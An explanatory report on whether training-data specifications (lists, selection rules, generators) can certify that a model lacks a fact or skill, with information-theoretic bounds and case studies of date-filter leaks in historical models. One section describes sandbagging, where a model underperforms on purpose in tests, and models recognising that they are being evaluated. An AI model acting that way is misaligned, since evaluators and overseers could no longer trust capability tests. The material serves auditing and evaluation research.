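# Can specifying training data by a generating procedure support verifiable claims about model capabilities

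## What a training-data certificate would claim, and who would rely on it

A training-data certificate is a claim about what an AI model cannot know or do, together with evidence about its training data that an outsider can check. The argument is that if the model learned only from a certain text, and the text does not contain a fact, then the model does not know that fact. A developer might want to use this argument to show that a model does not know a weapons protocol or last year's share prices. Whether the argument works depends largely on how models acquire knowledge.

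### From training to prompt

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network acts on the units after it. An algorithm sets these weights during training by running the model on examples and adjusting them to reduce its mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, describes model training in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with a broad stock of information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls this the key stage for a model's core knowledge. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is further training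 on a smaller, more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some post-training data come from other models. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so information from the teacher's training data can reach the student even if it appears in no document that the student's developer collected.

A model's corpus is all the data that shaped its weights, at every stage of training. A developer who publishes only the pre-training texts has described only part of the corpus.

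After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but the model can still use facts and examples in the user's prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. A model can therefore answer a question from its weights or from its prompt, and training data affect only the weights. Products can add other sources of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. A model's weights could contain nothing about yesterday's election while the product built on it finds the result online.

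Knowing a fact also differs from being able to perform a task. Suppose someone sets the combination of a safe by drawing six digits at random. A model that never saw the combination can only guess it, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right each time. But a capable model might still work out how to open the safe without the combination, using texts on locks, metals and mechanics that don't mention that safe.

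Some experimental evidence supports separating what a model knows from what it can do. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. When they asked the 2024 model about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025, it did not know of the tool and made up an answer. Yet the average score on seven general benchmarks ranged only from 39.4 to 41.8 across the twelve models, so leaving out eleven years of text removed facts but barely changed general ability. These were 1.3-billion-parameter models on broad tests, so the results do not show what happens to a specialised skill when its literature is missing. The *Singapore Consensus* says researchers do not yet understand which capabilities data curation works for.

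### A list, a rule or a program

A developer can specify a corpus in three ways. The most direct is an enumerated corpus, a complete list of the items. For example, the list might contain 500 numbered children's stories, each with a digital fingerprint. An auditor, the outside party who checks the certificate and need not trust the developer, can search all 500 for the safe's combination. The same approach works at a larger scale. *OPEN-1B* (2026) released a model's training data with its weights and training recipe, and tied the whole run to a single hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data it was computed from.

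A selection rule picks out existing items without naming them, as in "English text published before 1931". The rule lets an auditor reason about texts that nobody has read. For example, a book from 1925 will not report the outcome of a 1950 election. This reasoning depends on accurate dates. Yan and colleagues used such a rule, keeping web pages according to the year in which a crawler collected them. They point out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. This error is harmless for their purpose, because a crawler cannot collect text before it is written.

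The developer can also hand over a generator, a program or model that produces the corpus from stated inputs. For example, a twenty-line program could print a million addition sums, using a random-number routine to choose the numbers. The routine starts from a seed, a number that fixes every later choice, so anyone who runs the program with seed 7 gets the same million lines. The auditor can reason about everything the program could print, because it prints only digits, plus signs and equals signs. The safe's six digits may well appear as the answer to some sum, but nothing in the corpus connects them to a safe. If the generator is itself a language model, the auditor loses most of this advantage, because the corpus can reflect anything that model learned in its own training.

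### What an outsider can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, popularized the phrase "verifiable claims". It defines these as "falsifiable statements" whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. The aim is for confidence in a claim to match the available evidence, which the report explicitly distinguishes from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof.

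They complain that many of the claims AI developers make are too vague to assess. One of their sample claims is a promise to act in a way that aligns with society's interests, and it is hard to imagine what finding would refute it. A training-data certificate could contain a more specific claim, such as "The model with this fingerprint cannot state the combination of this safe unless the prompt supplies it, because no item on this list contains the combination." An outsider could refute that by finding an item that contains the combination, or by getting the model to produce the digits more often than chance would allow.

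The 2020 report also borrows a scheme from aviation, nuclear power and defence, where engineers set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. The argument links the evidence to the claim, and a claim made without justification counts as an assumption. In a certificate, the claim would be that the model lacks a certain capability, and the evidence would be the specification of the corpus and a record of the training. The argument would be the inference that the model lacks the capability because it is absent from the data, which becomes an assumption if it is left unstated, as it easily can be.

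Most current documentation does not even provide adequate evidence. Developers commonly describe a model in a short document called a model card, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that without cryptographic checks or outside oversight, these cards remain self-declared statements. Publishing the data does not fully solve the problem. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, notes that the same code and data can yield different weights on different runs. An outsider who repeats the training and gets different weights has therefore learned little, and no one could tell if the developer had disclosed a false or partial training set. *OPEN-1B* tries to address this by letting anyone check every operation on every data sample.

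### Why not simply test the model?

Developers already argue that their models are safe because the models lack dangerous abilities, and they support this claim mostly with tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) calls these inability arguments and observes that safety cases until then had rested mainly on them. Passing a test shows that a model has the tested ability, but failing doesn't show that the model lacks it. The testers may have prompted the model badly or withheld a tool it needed, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

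Testers can partly remedy this by fine-tuning the model on examples of good performance at nearly identical tasks, which should make it hard for the model to feign failure. According to Balesni and colleagues, the examples must come from a source at least as capable as the model is when it isn't holding back, and they must teach methods that suit this particular model. In tasks with many steps, the situations the model meets in the test drift away from those in the training examples, so the guarantee is weaker for the most realistic tasks.

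Two years later, little had improved. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. That finding concerned behaviour rather than abilities, but the same awareness would make a failed ability test harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

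Evidence about how a model was made does not depend on the tester's skill or on whether the model performs as well as it can when tested. Balesni and colleagues give what they call a trivial example in a footnote. The architecture and training data of GPT-2, a text model that OpenAI released in 2019, are enough to show that it cannot process audio, so testers don't need to search for a prompt that would elicit the ability.

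The example is more clear-cut than most certificates could be, though, mainly because GPT-2's architecture accepts only text and so cannot take in a sound recording. Virology and share prices can be written as text, so a certificate about them would have to rely on the training data alone. Even the audio claim holds only for GPT-2 by itself, because a system that combines it with a speech transcription program can handle recordings. Balesni and colleagues also caution that a highly autonomous system could gain such tools without its deployer intending it.

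### Regulators, downloaders and economists

Regulators have begun to ask fairly general questions about training data. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI governance, notes that the European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and that China requires the data to come from lawful sources. It also says that developers are more opaque about training data than about any other subject, and argues that rules triggered only by a model's properties are incomplete, because a fairly small model can match larger ones if it trains on sufficiently specific data. A content summary provides much less than a certificate would, because it can tell a regulator which kinds of text were included but cannot show that a particular protocol was excluded.

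A regulator must also consider that a developer may have reasons to mislead it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits, and judge the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only the highest level lets auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Investors and insurers, who the paper says also need reliable verification, face the same limit.

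Anyone who downloads open weights can switch off filters outside the model and retrain the model as they like, so the *Singapore Consensus* treats careful curation of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. A downloader who relies on what a certificate says about that data also needs to know that the claim applies to the file on their own disk. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed record of dataset versions, code, settings and random seeds, bound to the fingerprint of the finished file. The signature shows who made the claim and about which file, but it will still verify if the signer lied about the data.

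Economists probably have the most immediate use for certificates. They like to test forecasting methods on past data, but a model that appears to predict the 2008 crash may simply have read about it. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that a correct answer about the period the training data cover could come from either skill or memory. They found that models could recall exact economic figures, and that telling a model to ignore later information did not prevent this. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, accept such forecasts only if there is no leakage between the model's training data and the researcher's sample.

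Several groups have built models to meet that condition. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers models with fixed, open weights and a defined cutoff date. Yan and colleagues tested how much the condition matters by having their models rate 61,290 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price, then trading on the ratings in a simulation. The strategy earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 3.20 when the models had no training data from the year in question. It earned 3.65 when the latest model rated every year, including years covered by its training data.

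An economist in this position can often make do with good documentation, because the model's developers usually want the cutoff to hold as much as the economist does, and the main danger is that later data gets in by accident. A regulator who relied on the same documents would be trusting a company's claims about its own product.

### Five conditions

Whoever relies on it, a certificate supports its conclusion only if all of the following hold. The safe can serve as the example again.

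1. The claim fits the evidence. Missing text may show that a model does not know the combination. It does not show that the model cannot work out how to open the safe.
2. The specification is complete. It covers post-training as well as pre-training, and the combination does not sit somewhere in the corpus in a form that a search would miss, such as a scanned note or a translation.
3. Training matched the specification. The developer produced these weights from that corpus, with nothing added.
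4. The model did not infer the missing matter from what remained. Six random digits are safe in this respect. If the owner used a birthday, a biography in the corpus may be enough.
5. Deployment does not supply it, whether through the prompt, a search tool or later fine-tuning.

An auditor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five conditions, given the ones before it, should be only about 77 per cent confident that all five hold (0.95^5). Strong evidence for one condition cannot make up for weak evidence for another. For example, a perfect cryptographic record of training does not help if the combination was easy to guess, such as the owner's birthday.

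The condition on deployment can also stop being true after the auditor has signed. Developers keep models current by fine-tuning them and connecting them to databases of recent facts. In their 2026 auditing paper, Brundage and colleagues ask that findings state their assumptions and expire automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. Under that approach, a certificate issued in March for a model without web access would stop covering the product as soon as the developer switched on search in April.

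## Choosing a claim that missing data can support

A developer settles the first of the five conditions by choosing what to claim. That choice also determines how hard the fourth condition will be to meet, because a model can work out some missing facts from the remaining text but can only guess at others. A contingent fact, such as a randomly generated password, could have been otherwise and cannot be deduced from the rest of the corpus. A derivable fact follows from what the corpus contains, or at least could be inferred from it by a good reasoner. The argument from missing data is a short proof for contingent facts, but it fails for derivable ones, however carefully the developer has searched the corpus.

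### Guessing at a random secret

Suppose the secret, K, has M equally likely values. For the six-digit combination of the safe, M is a million. Training computes the weights only from a corpus and some random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. Suppose K is independent of all these inputs, meaning that someone who had the whole corpus and a full record of the random choices would still find all M values equally likely. Then someone who has the weights would also find them equally likely.

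Now a user who knows nothing about K types a prompt. The model's answer depends on the weights, the prompt and perhaps some further random choices, all independent of K. Any particular answer is right with probability 1/M, so the model's overall chance of being right is at most 1/M, regardless of which answers it gives most often.

This proof doesn't depend on the model's size or intelligence. A model far more capable than any that exists today would still have a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe. The proof therefore holds as models improve, while arguments that rest on failed tests tend to weaken.

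Cryptographers have standard terms for these quantities. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making strong keys from noisy data such as fingerprints, defines the predictability of a secret as the probability of its most likely value. Min-entropy expresses that probability in bits, so a predictability of 2^-40 is a min-entropy of 40 bits. The preliminaries of *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions* (2025) include the two lemmas that the proof above needs. One is that learning something independent of a secret leaves its min-entropy unchanged, and the other is that processing the data you hold can't make the secret easier to guess.

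Predictability also covers secrets whose values are not equally likely. Suppose one safe owner in a hundred chooses 123456. A model that has learned this habit will open one in a hundred of the safes it has never read about, so the certificate should put the chance at 1 per cent rather than one in a million. The certificate should also state how many tries it allows, because someone who can test a thousand different answers on a safe with a random combination has one chance in a thousand of opening it.

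The password has to be independent of people's decisions as well as of the training text. A developer who knows the password could, in principle, choose training settings that encode it.

A model may guess without indicating that it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A certificate should therefore not guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it lacks the information.

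Their paper also contains a formal model of contingent facts, which they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the other answers. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. They show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model can easily fail to learn a fact it saw, so an auditor cannot conclude from a wrong answer that the fact was missing from the corpus.

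### What a small leak costs

Suppose the corpus is not quite independent of K and contains a message about it. If there are at most 2^b possible messages, the leak is at most b bits. The guesser has one best guess for each possible message, so there are at most 2^b guesses in all. The guesser can succeed only if K is one of them, so the chance of success is at most 2^b/M.

A 40-bit password has 2^40 possible values, so the chance of guessing it is about one in 1.1 trillion. If a help-desk note in the corpus reveals three bits, the chance rises eightfold, to about one in 137 billion. A 20-bit leak would raise it to about one in a million, and a 40-bit leak would raise the bound to 1, making it useless. *Fuzzy Extractors* gives the general rule that a message with at most 2^b possible values removes at most b bits of min-entropy, whatever else the guesser already knew.

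The auditor needs a cap on the leak because an average can look safe when the risk is high. The same paper gives an example of two 1,000-bit strings that are identical half the time and independent otherwise. Someone who has seen one string is missing 500 bits of the other on average, but can guess it correctly slightly more than half the time by repeating the string they saw. Similarly, a developer who reports that 20 of the password's 40 bits stayed secret "on average" might have a corpus that gives away the whole password with probability one half.

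*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) gives a similar bound by comparing a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work. For any prompt, the real model must be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe one to produce any given output. If the safe model would almost never reproduce the work by accident, the real model rarely will either. The guarantee doesn't help when the prompt is "print the following text" followed by the work, since the safe model would copy it too. A password certificate needs the same exception for prompts that contain the password.

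Their condition limits what each answer reveals, but leaks can add up over many answers. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the condition and still let a user recover training data word for word, at k bits per question. At three bits per question, fourteen questions would be enough to recover a 40-bit password. A limit on what entered the weights is more robust, because every answer draws on the same weights. If they contain only three bits about the password, asking more questions will not extract a fourth. Such a limit also covers people who download the weights and inspect them directly. By contrast, Vyas and colleagues point out that under their definition the weights could encode the entire training set, as long as the outputs never reveal it.

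Cohen proposes a different test that covers the user and the model together. It compares the real model with a "clean room", where the same user works with a model whose training data excluded the work and everything derived from it. If the user would be very unlikely to reproduce the work in the clean room, the test requires that they also be unlikely to reproduce it with the real model. Anything the user supplies is present in both cases, so it doesn't count against the model. An auditor could use this test to define "unless the prompt supplies it" precisely.

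### How much a generator can carry

When a program generates the corpus, the auditor can bound how much information the corpus contains about the world. The output depends only on the program and its seed. If the seed is random, such as a roll of dice, all the information about the world must come from the program's text, so a corpus generated by a program L bits long contains at most L bits of it.

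The formal reason is the data processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states it as the rule that no transformation of data, deterministic or random, can increase the information they hold about their source. That result concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out a single lucky run. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Leonid Levin with a version for individual strings, in which deterministic processing adds no more than a constant. *Algorithmic Statistics* deals with random processing, where a gain of d bits has a probability of roughly 2^-d or less. Random processing could therefore produce 40 bits of information about the world, but the odds are around one in a trillion. These possible gains are why the ceiling is "about" L bits.

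L has to include every file and library that the program reads, as well as the seed if the developer chose it. A developer who tries a million seeds and keeps the one whose output they like best can pass on up to 20 bits that way.

A 10-kilobyte program contains 80,000 bits, enough to hold 2,000 passwords of 40 bits each. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits, since there are some 500 plausible years, so the program could instead hold nearly 9,000 founding years. The ceiling alone therefore can't show that a particular password is absent. The claim is credible because 10 kilobytes is only a few hundred lines, so an auditor can read all of them and ask the developer to explain any number that has no obvious purpose.

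The ceiling is useful by itself for claims about large amounts of knowledge. The birthdays of a million people take about 8.5 million bits to record, over a hundred times what the program can hold. If the model got half of them right, it must have had another source.

Now suppose the program calls a language model with 7 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, stored at 16 bits each. L rises to about 1.1 × 10^11 bits, 1.4 million times as much, and nobody can read the weights as one reads code. The model may not use all of those bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which left them nothing to learn except the data themselves, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. That lowers the ceiling to about 2.5 × 10^10 bits, which is still room for 600 million passwords. The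 bound is therefore useless for a corpus that a model wrote, and the auditor has to ask what that model was trained on.

### Facts that a model can work out

None of these bounds can show that a model doesn't know a derivable fact. A theorem is an extreme case. It could not have been otherwise, so it has one possible value rather than M, and the proof's "at most 1/M" becomes "at most 100 per cent". The bound is therefore consistent with a model knowing the theorem even if its corpus is empty.

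A program can become highly skilled with an almost empty training corpus. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. As Finzi and colleagues describe it, it reached superhuman strength with no human data, using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to write down. A certificate saying that AlphaZero's developers gave it no text on Go strategy would have been accurate. A reader could have correctly inferred from it that AlphaZero couldn't name a Go champion, but would have been wrong to infer that it couldn't beat one.

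A result in mathematics suggests that games are not a special case, despite their fixed rules and clear winners. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than n, as n to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. Many papers on the problem had brought little improvement, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The proof constructs, for infinitely many n, arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof.

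No corpus contained this result before the model found it, so a developer could truthfully have certified that it was missing. But the mathematical tools were not new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, though using them on this problem apparently was. They came from algebraic number theory, which OpenAI calls a very different part of mathematics. A developer who tried to prevent the discovery by deleting every paper on unit distances would have left these tools in the training data. The model was also a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics.

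Progress in reasoning does not seem to help in the same way with contingent facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions, many on obscure facts, and excluded any whose answer follows from a rule. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, however, small recent models have caught up with much larger old ones. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the proof, since a better reasoner still cannot deduce when a particular student contest began.

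### How a simple program can teach more than it contains

AlphaZero appears to conflict with the L-bit ceiling. Its rules and learning algorithm are short, and under classical information theory running them adds essentially no information, yet the trained weights hold megabytes of chess knowledge. Finzi and colleagues argue that the puzzle arises because the classical theory places no limit on how much the observer can compute. An observer with unlimited time could work out every good move from the rules, so it would gain nothing from AlphaZero's training. A real learner can't do this, so the results of the computation are useful to it.

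They propose a measure called epiplexity for what such a learner can gain from data. Among all the programs that can predict the data within a given limit on computing time, one has the smallest sum of its own length and the number of bits still needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of that program, and it measures the structure in the data that the learner can pick up. The remaining bits are what still looks random to the learner.

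Their experiments use cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers trained language models to look at a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the output was as unpredictable to them as noise. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs are equally short, so an auditor can't tell from their length how much a model will learn from them.

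Models also learned methods that the generator itself does not use. In one experiment, a program filled in a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, hid part of the table, and printed a sequence of symbols drawn from it. To predict the sequence well, a model had to estimate the hidden probabilities from the symbols so far, and the models learned to do that. The program only had to draw symbols, so an auditor who read every line of it would have found no estimation method. Reading the code is therefore a poor way to look for skills, though it is a good way to look for passwords.

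A ceiling on skill like the one on facts would help, because a model could then learn at most L bits of structure, plus a constant, from data generated by an L-bit program. Finzi and colleagues think there probably isn't such a ceiling, but they have not proved it. They prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of data can grow without limit, but they guarantee only very slow growth. For now, the case against a ceiling rests mainly on the experiments and on systems like AlphaZero. Epiplexity also counts structure of any kind, so a regulator could not tell from a high score whether the model had learned anything dangerous.

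None of this contradicts the data processing inequality. A model trained on the output of rule 54 may become very good at predicting rule 54, but it will have no information about who won an election.

Limits on computing can also help the developer. If the corpus contains the password only in strongly encrypted form, an observer with unlimited time might recover it, but the encrypted text looks like noise to any real learner. Kalai and colleagues note more generally that no AI, however capable, can escape the limits of computational complexity. This kind of claim is weaker than the 1/M proof because it depends on the strength of the encryption and on how much computing power the attacker has. An unprotected fingerprint of a 40-bit password, for example, would be a poor choice because a computer can try all 1.1 trillion candidates.

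### The economists' condition

Economists who test forecasts on past data need something close to independence, which Ludwig and colleagues define formally as "no training leakage". The condition holds if, for every text in the researcher's sample, knowing that the researcher picked it doesn't change the probability that it was in the model's training data. If the probability does change, the results can still be valid, but only if the changes are unrelated to how well the model predicts. When the researcher's texts are more likely than others to have been in the training data, and the model does better on texts it has seen, its measured accuracy will be too high.

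In tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, showed strong signs of leakage. When given the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress from 1973 to 2016, it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

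They also report that GPT-4o predicted whether bills would pass with 91.2 per cent accuracy for the House and 92.5 per cent for the Senate, which they attribute to leakage. This is much weaker evidence than the exact completions. Only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 per cent the Senate, so predicting failure every time would have scored 92.6 and 94.0 per cent.

Ludwig and colleagues describe several ways to meet the condition. A researcher can test a model with fixed, published weights only on documents that appeared later. Confidential documents also work, if the researcher can credibly show that they never became public. So does a random sample from a known collection, such as all economics papers from 2000 to 2020, because a random draw does not favour the papers that the model has read.

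Economists can use a random sample of papers to get a fair estimate of how well a model does on the whole collection, even if the model was trained on every paper in it. Random sampling doesn't help a regulator who wants to certify a model's ignorance, because that requires the texts to be absent from the training data.

The formal condition also covers only whether each text was itself in the training data. A newspaper story reporting that a bill passed is a different text from the bill's description, so the story could be in the training data without violating the condition. A certificate that the model has no information about the bill's outcome would have to rule out the story too, and any other text that depends on the outcome. Using only later events avoids both problems.

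### Claims from strongest to weakest

The more plausible it is that a fact is independent of everything in the corpus, the more a developer can rely on its absence from the data. The claims below are ordered from those where independence is very plausible to those where it is not plausible at all.

1. "The model cannot state this randomly drawn password." Independence is very plausible if the password stayed out of the corpus, and close to certain if a machine drew it after training had ended. The auditor can put a number on the claim, 1/M, and adjust it for a leak of known size.

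2. "The model does not know the birthdays of these private individuals." Independence is plausible, because birthdays follow almost no pattern. The main danger is a copy that the developer missed, perhaps in an obituary or a club newsletter. A lucky guess is right one time in 365, so a test needs questions about many people.

3. "The model does not know what happened after its cutoff date." Independence holds only for the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. Text from before an election can report the polls, and with two candidates even a blind guess is right half the time. A developer could defend the claim that the model does no better than the best forecast from earlier information. The exact number of votes is closer to a random secret than the name of the winner is.

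4. "The model does not know this specialist fact." Independence varies from fact to fact, and is often doubtful. A supplier's catalogue number is arbitrary, whereas a chemist can estimate the boiling point of a compound from its structure and from similar compounds. A model may also be able to piece together a result from hints scattered across many documents. The developer would have to show by experiment that a model trained on the remaining text can't infer the fact.

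5. "The model cannot perform this skill." Independence is not plausible, because skills such as finding a flaw in software or proving a theorem depend on general principles that turn up all over any broad corpus. Removing the specialist literature may make a model worse at the task, but the 1/M proof gives no indication of how much worse.

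## Defining the corpus by a list or by a rule for selecting text

Each of these claims depends on something being absent from the corpus, so the second of the five conditions is that the developer must say exactly what the corpus contains. For text that already exists, most certificates will need both a selection rule and a complete list of the selected items, because the rule is easier to reason about but only the list shows which items were selected.

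### Making a list that an auditor can search

A usable list gives every item an identifier, a source and a fingerprint, and it fixes the version of the text. Online archives change, so the same query may return a different corpus a few months later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and three small models trained on it. To keep the text from changing, Kocur froze the collection on 3 August 2026, published a list of its 298,102 files, and published every later exclusion with the rule behind it. Anyone can use these records to reproduce the training text from the frozen files.

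The steps before the freeze are harder to check. Kocur's software had already deleted lines in which fewer than 55 per cent of the words were alphabetic, mainly to remove tables and garbled scans. Those lines contained 47 per cent of the four-digit strings between 1919 and 2029. Deleting them kept those dates out of training but also removed clues that a document was too recent. An auditor should therefore ask for both the text the developer first downloaded and the cleaned version.

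*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) compares several ways to make a corpus searchable. The simplest is to store the text and scan it, which is slow. A full-text index is much faster, but the one the paper cites takes 1.8 times as much space as the corpus. The paper's own tool needs only about 3 per cent of the corpus's size. It cuts the text into consecutive 50-character pieces and records a hash of each in a compact table called a Bloom filter. The table wrongly reports a piece as present about one time in a thousand, but it never misses a piece it has recorded. Because the table contains no readable text, developers can let outsiders query a corpus they have no right to republish.

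This tool wouldn't help with the safe, though. It matches only whole 50-character pieces, and only a passage of at least 99 characters is certain to contain one. A search for a six-digit combination would find nothing even if the combination appeared on every page.

Searching a corpus can also reveal errors in the developer's description of it. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) searched the indexed training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from US Federal Reserve statements and minutes. The latest it found were from 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff given in the model's documentation. The training text therefore included less than the documentation implied. If it had instead included text from after the stated cutoff, a certificate relying on that cutoff would have been invalid.

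### What it means for a text to be in the corpus

An auditor who searches a corpus and finds nothing learns little without knowing what counts as a match. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) defines membership in a corpus using three adjustable parts: a sequence length, a measure of how different two sequences are, and a tolerance ε. A sequence counts as a member if the corpus contains any sequence of that length that differs from it by at most ε. Setting ε to zero requires an exact match. A larger ε makes a claim of absence stronger because the claim also rules out similar sequences.

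Exact matching easily misses text that is formatted differently. A search for "295174" will miss "295 174", although a model could learn the number from either. The auditor can't make up for this by questioning the model, because it may have been trained on a text without memorising it.

As a compromise, many developers identify duplicates by the word sequences that documents share. Kocur broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words, then divided the number of sequences two documents shared by the number that appeared in either. Kocur counted two documents as duplicates if this ratio, called Jaccard similarity, was 0.8 or more. To save time, Kocur used an approximate method that finds a pair scoring exactly 0.8 77 per cent of the time, and a pair scoring 0.9 about 99 per cent of the time.

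After removing these duplicates, Kocur set aside 2,944 documents for testing and found that 51 of them still had at least 90 per cent of their five-word sequences in the training text. Some were the same newspaper issue under two library identifiers, with a similarity of about 0.75. Containment, the share of a document's sequences that also appear in another text, is more useful for a certificate than Jaccard similarity. If a 300-page report reprints a one-page memo, the memo's containment is 1, while the Jaccard similarity between the two documents is about 1/300.

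Neither measure detects shared meaning. Kocur points out that a clean transcription of a book and a poor scan of an edition in older spelling share few word sequences. A paraphrase may share none with the original, and a translation almost certainly shares none. An auditor can therefore verify mechanically that no passage resembles a given text, but needs judgement to conclude that no passage conveys a given fact.

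### Two models of the past

Models trained only on old text are a good test of selection rules because the rule is simple and its failures are easy to spot. If a model with a 1913 cutoff mentions the Second World War, the rule has failed to keep out later text, whereas a leaked step in a chemical procedure would be much harder to recognise.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. One of their aims is to see whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program from a few examples.

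*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes training TypewriterLM, a smaller model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent of them from books that Harvard Library digitised.

Both models can state facts that postdate the text they were meant to be trained on. When someone asked talkie who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. Nobody in 1930 could have named three laws that did not yet exist, even if they had guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, so later text must have entered the corpus. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the 13-billion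 version in another. They say the larger version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

This happened even though they had filtered the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic word sequences. Luo and colleagues also filtered their corpus, but TypewriterLM still generated text stating that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

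### How later text gets past a date rule

Luo and colleagues traced these two answers to their probable sources. Their filter used the main date in each item's catalogue record, which is the year of printing for a book but may be the year the series began for a journal or other serial. The passage on Czechoslovakia came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which started in 1882, and the one on civil rights from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789. The stated rule was "published by 1913", but the software applied the rule "catalogue date no later than 1913", which can admit serial volumes printed after 1913. A certificate has to describe the rule that the software applied.

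The evidence for the source is good but not conclusive. TypewriterLM dated the Czechoslovak republic to 27 November 1918, whereas the passage gives 18 October. Luo and colleagues also haven't traced the source of a third answer, that the International Labour Organization dates from 1919. This information may have reached the model by a route they haven't found.

A correctly dated book can still contain later material, such as the modern introductions and footnotes that Levine and colleagues mention. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses. A "Harvard College Library" stamp reveals very little about later periods, but they report that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

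Kocur had a similar problem with translations. One source, a library of transcribed literature, classified books by the period of the original work, so the corpus included 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s and 79 other translations still in copyright. The error was found only after training. These 90 documents make up 0.04 per cent of the corpus. Adding every translation whose translator lived past 1918, and every other work whose author did, gives an upper bound of 0.38 per cent for that source.

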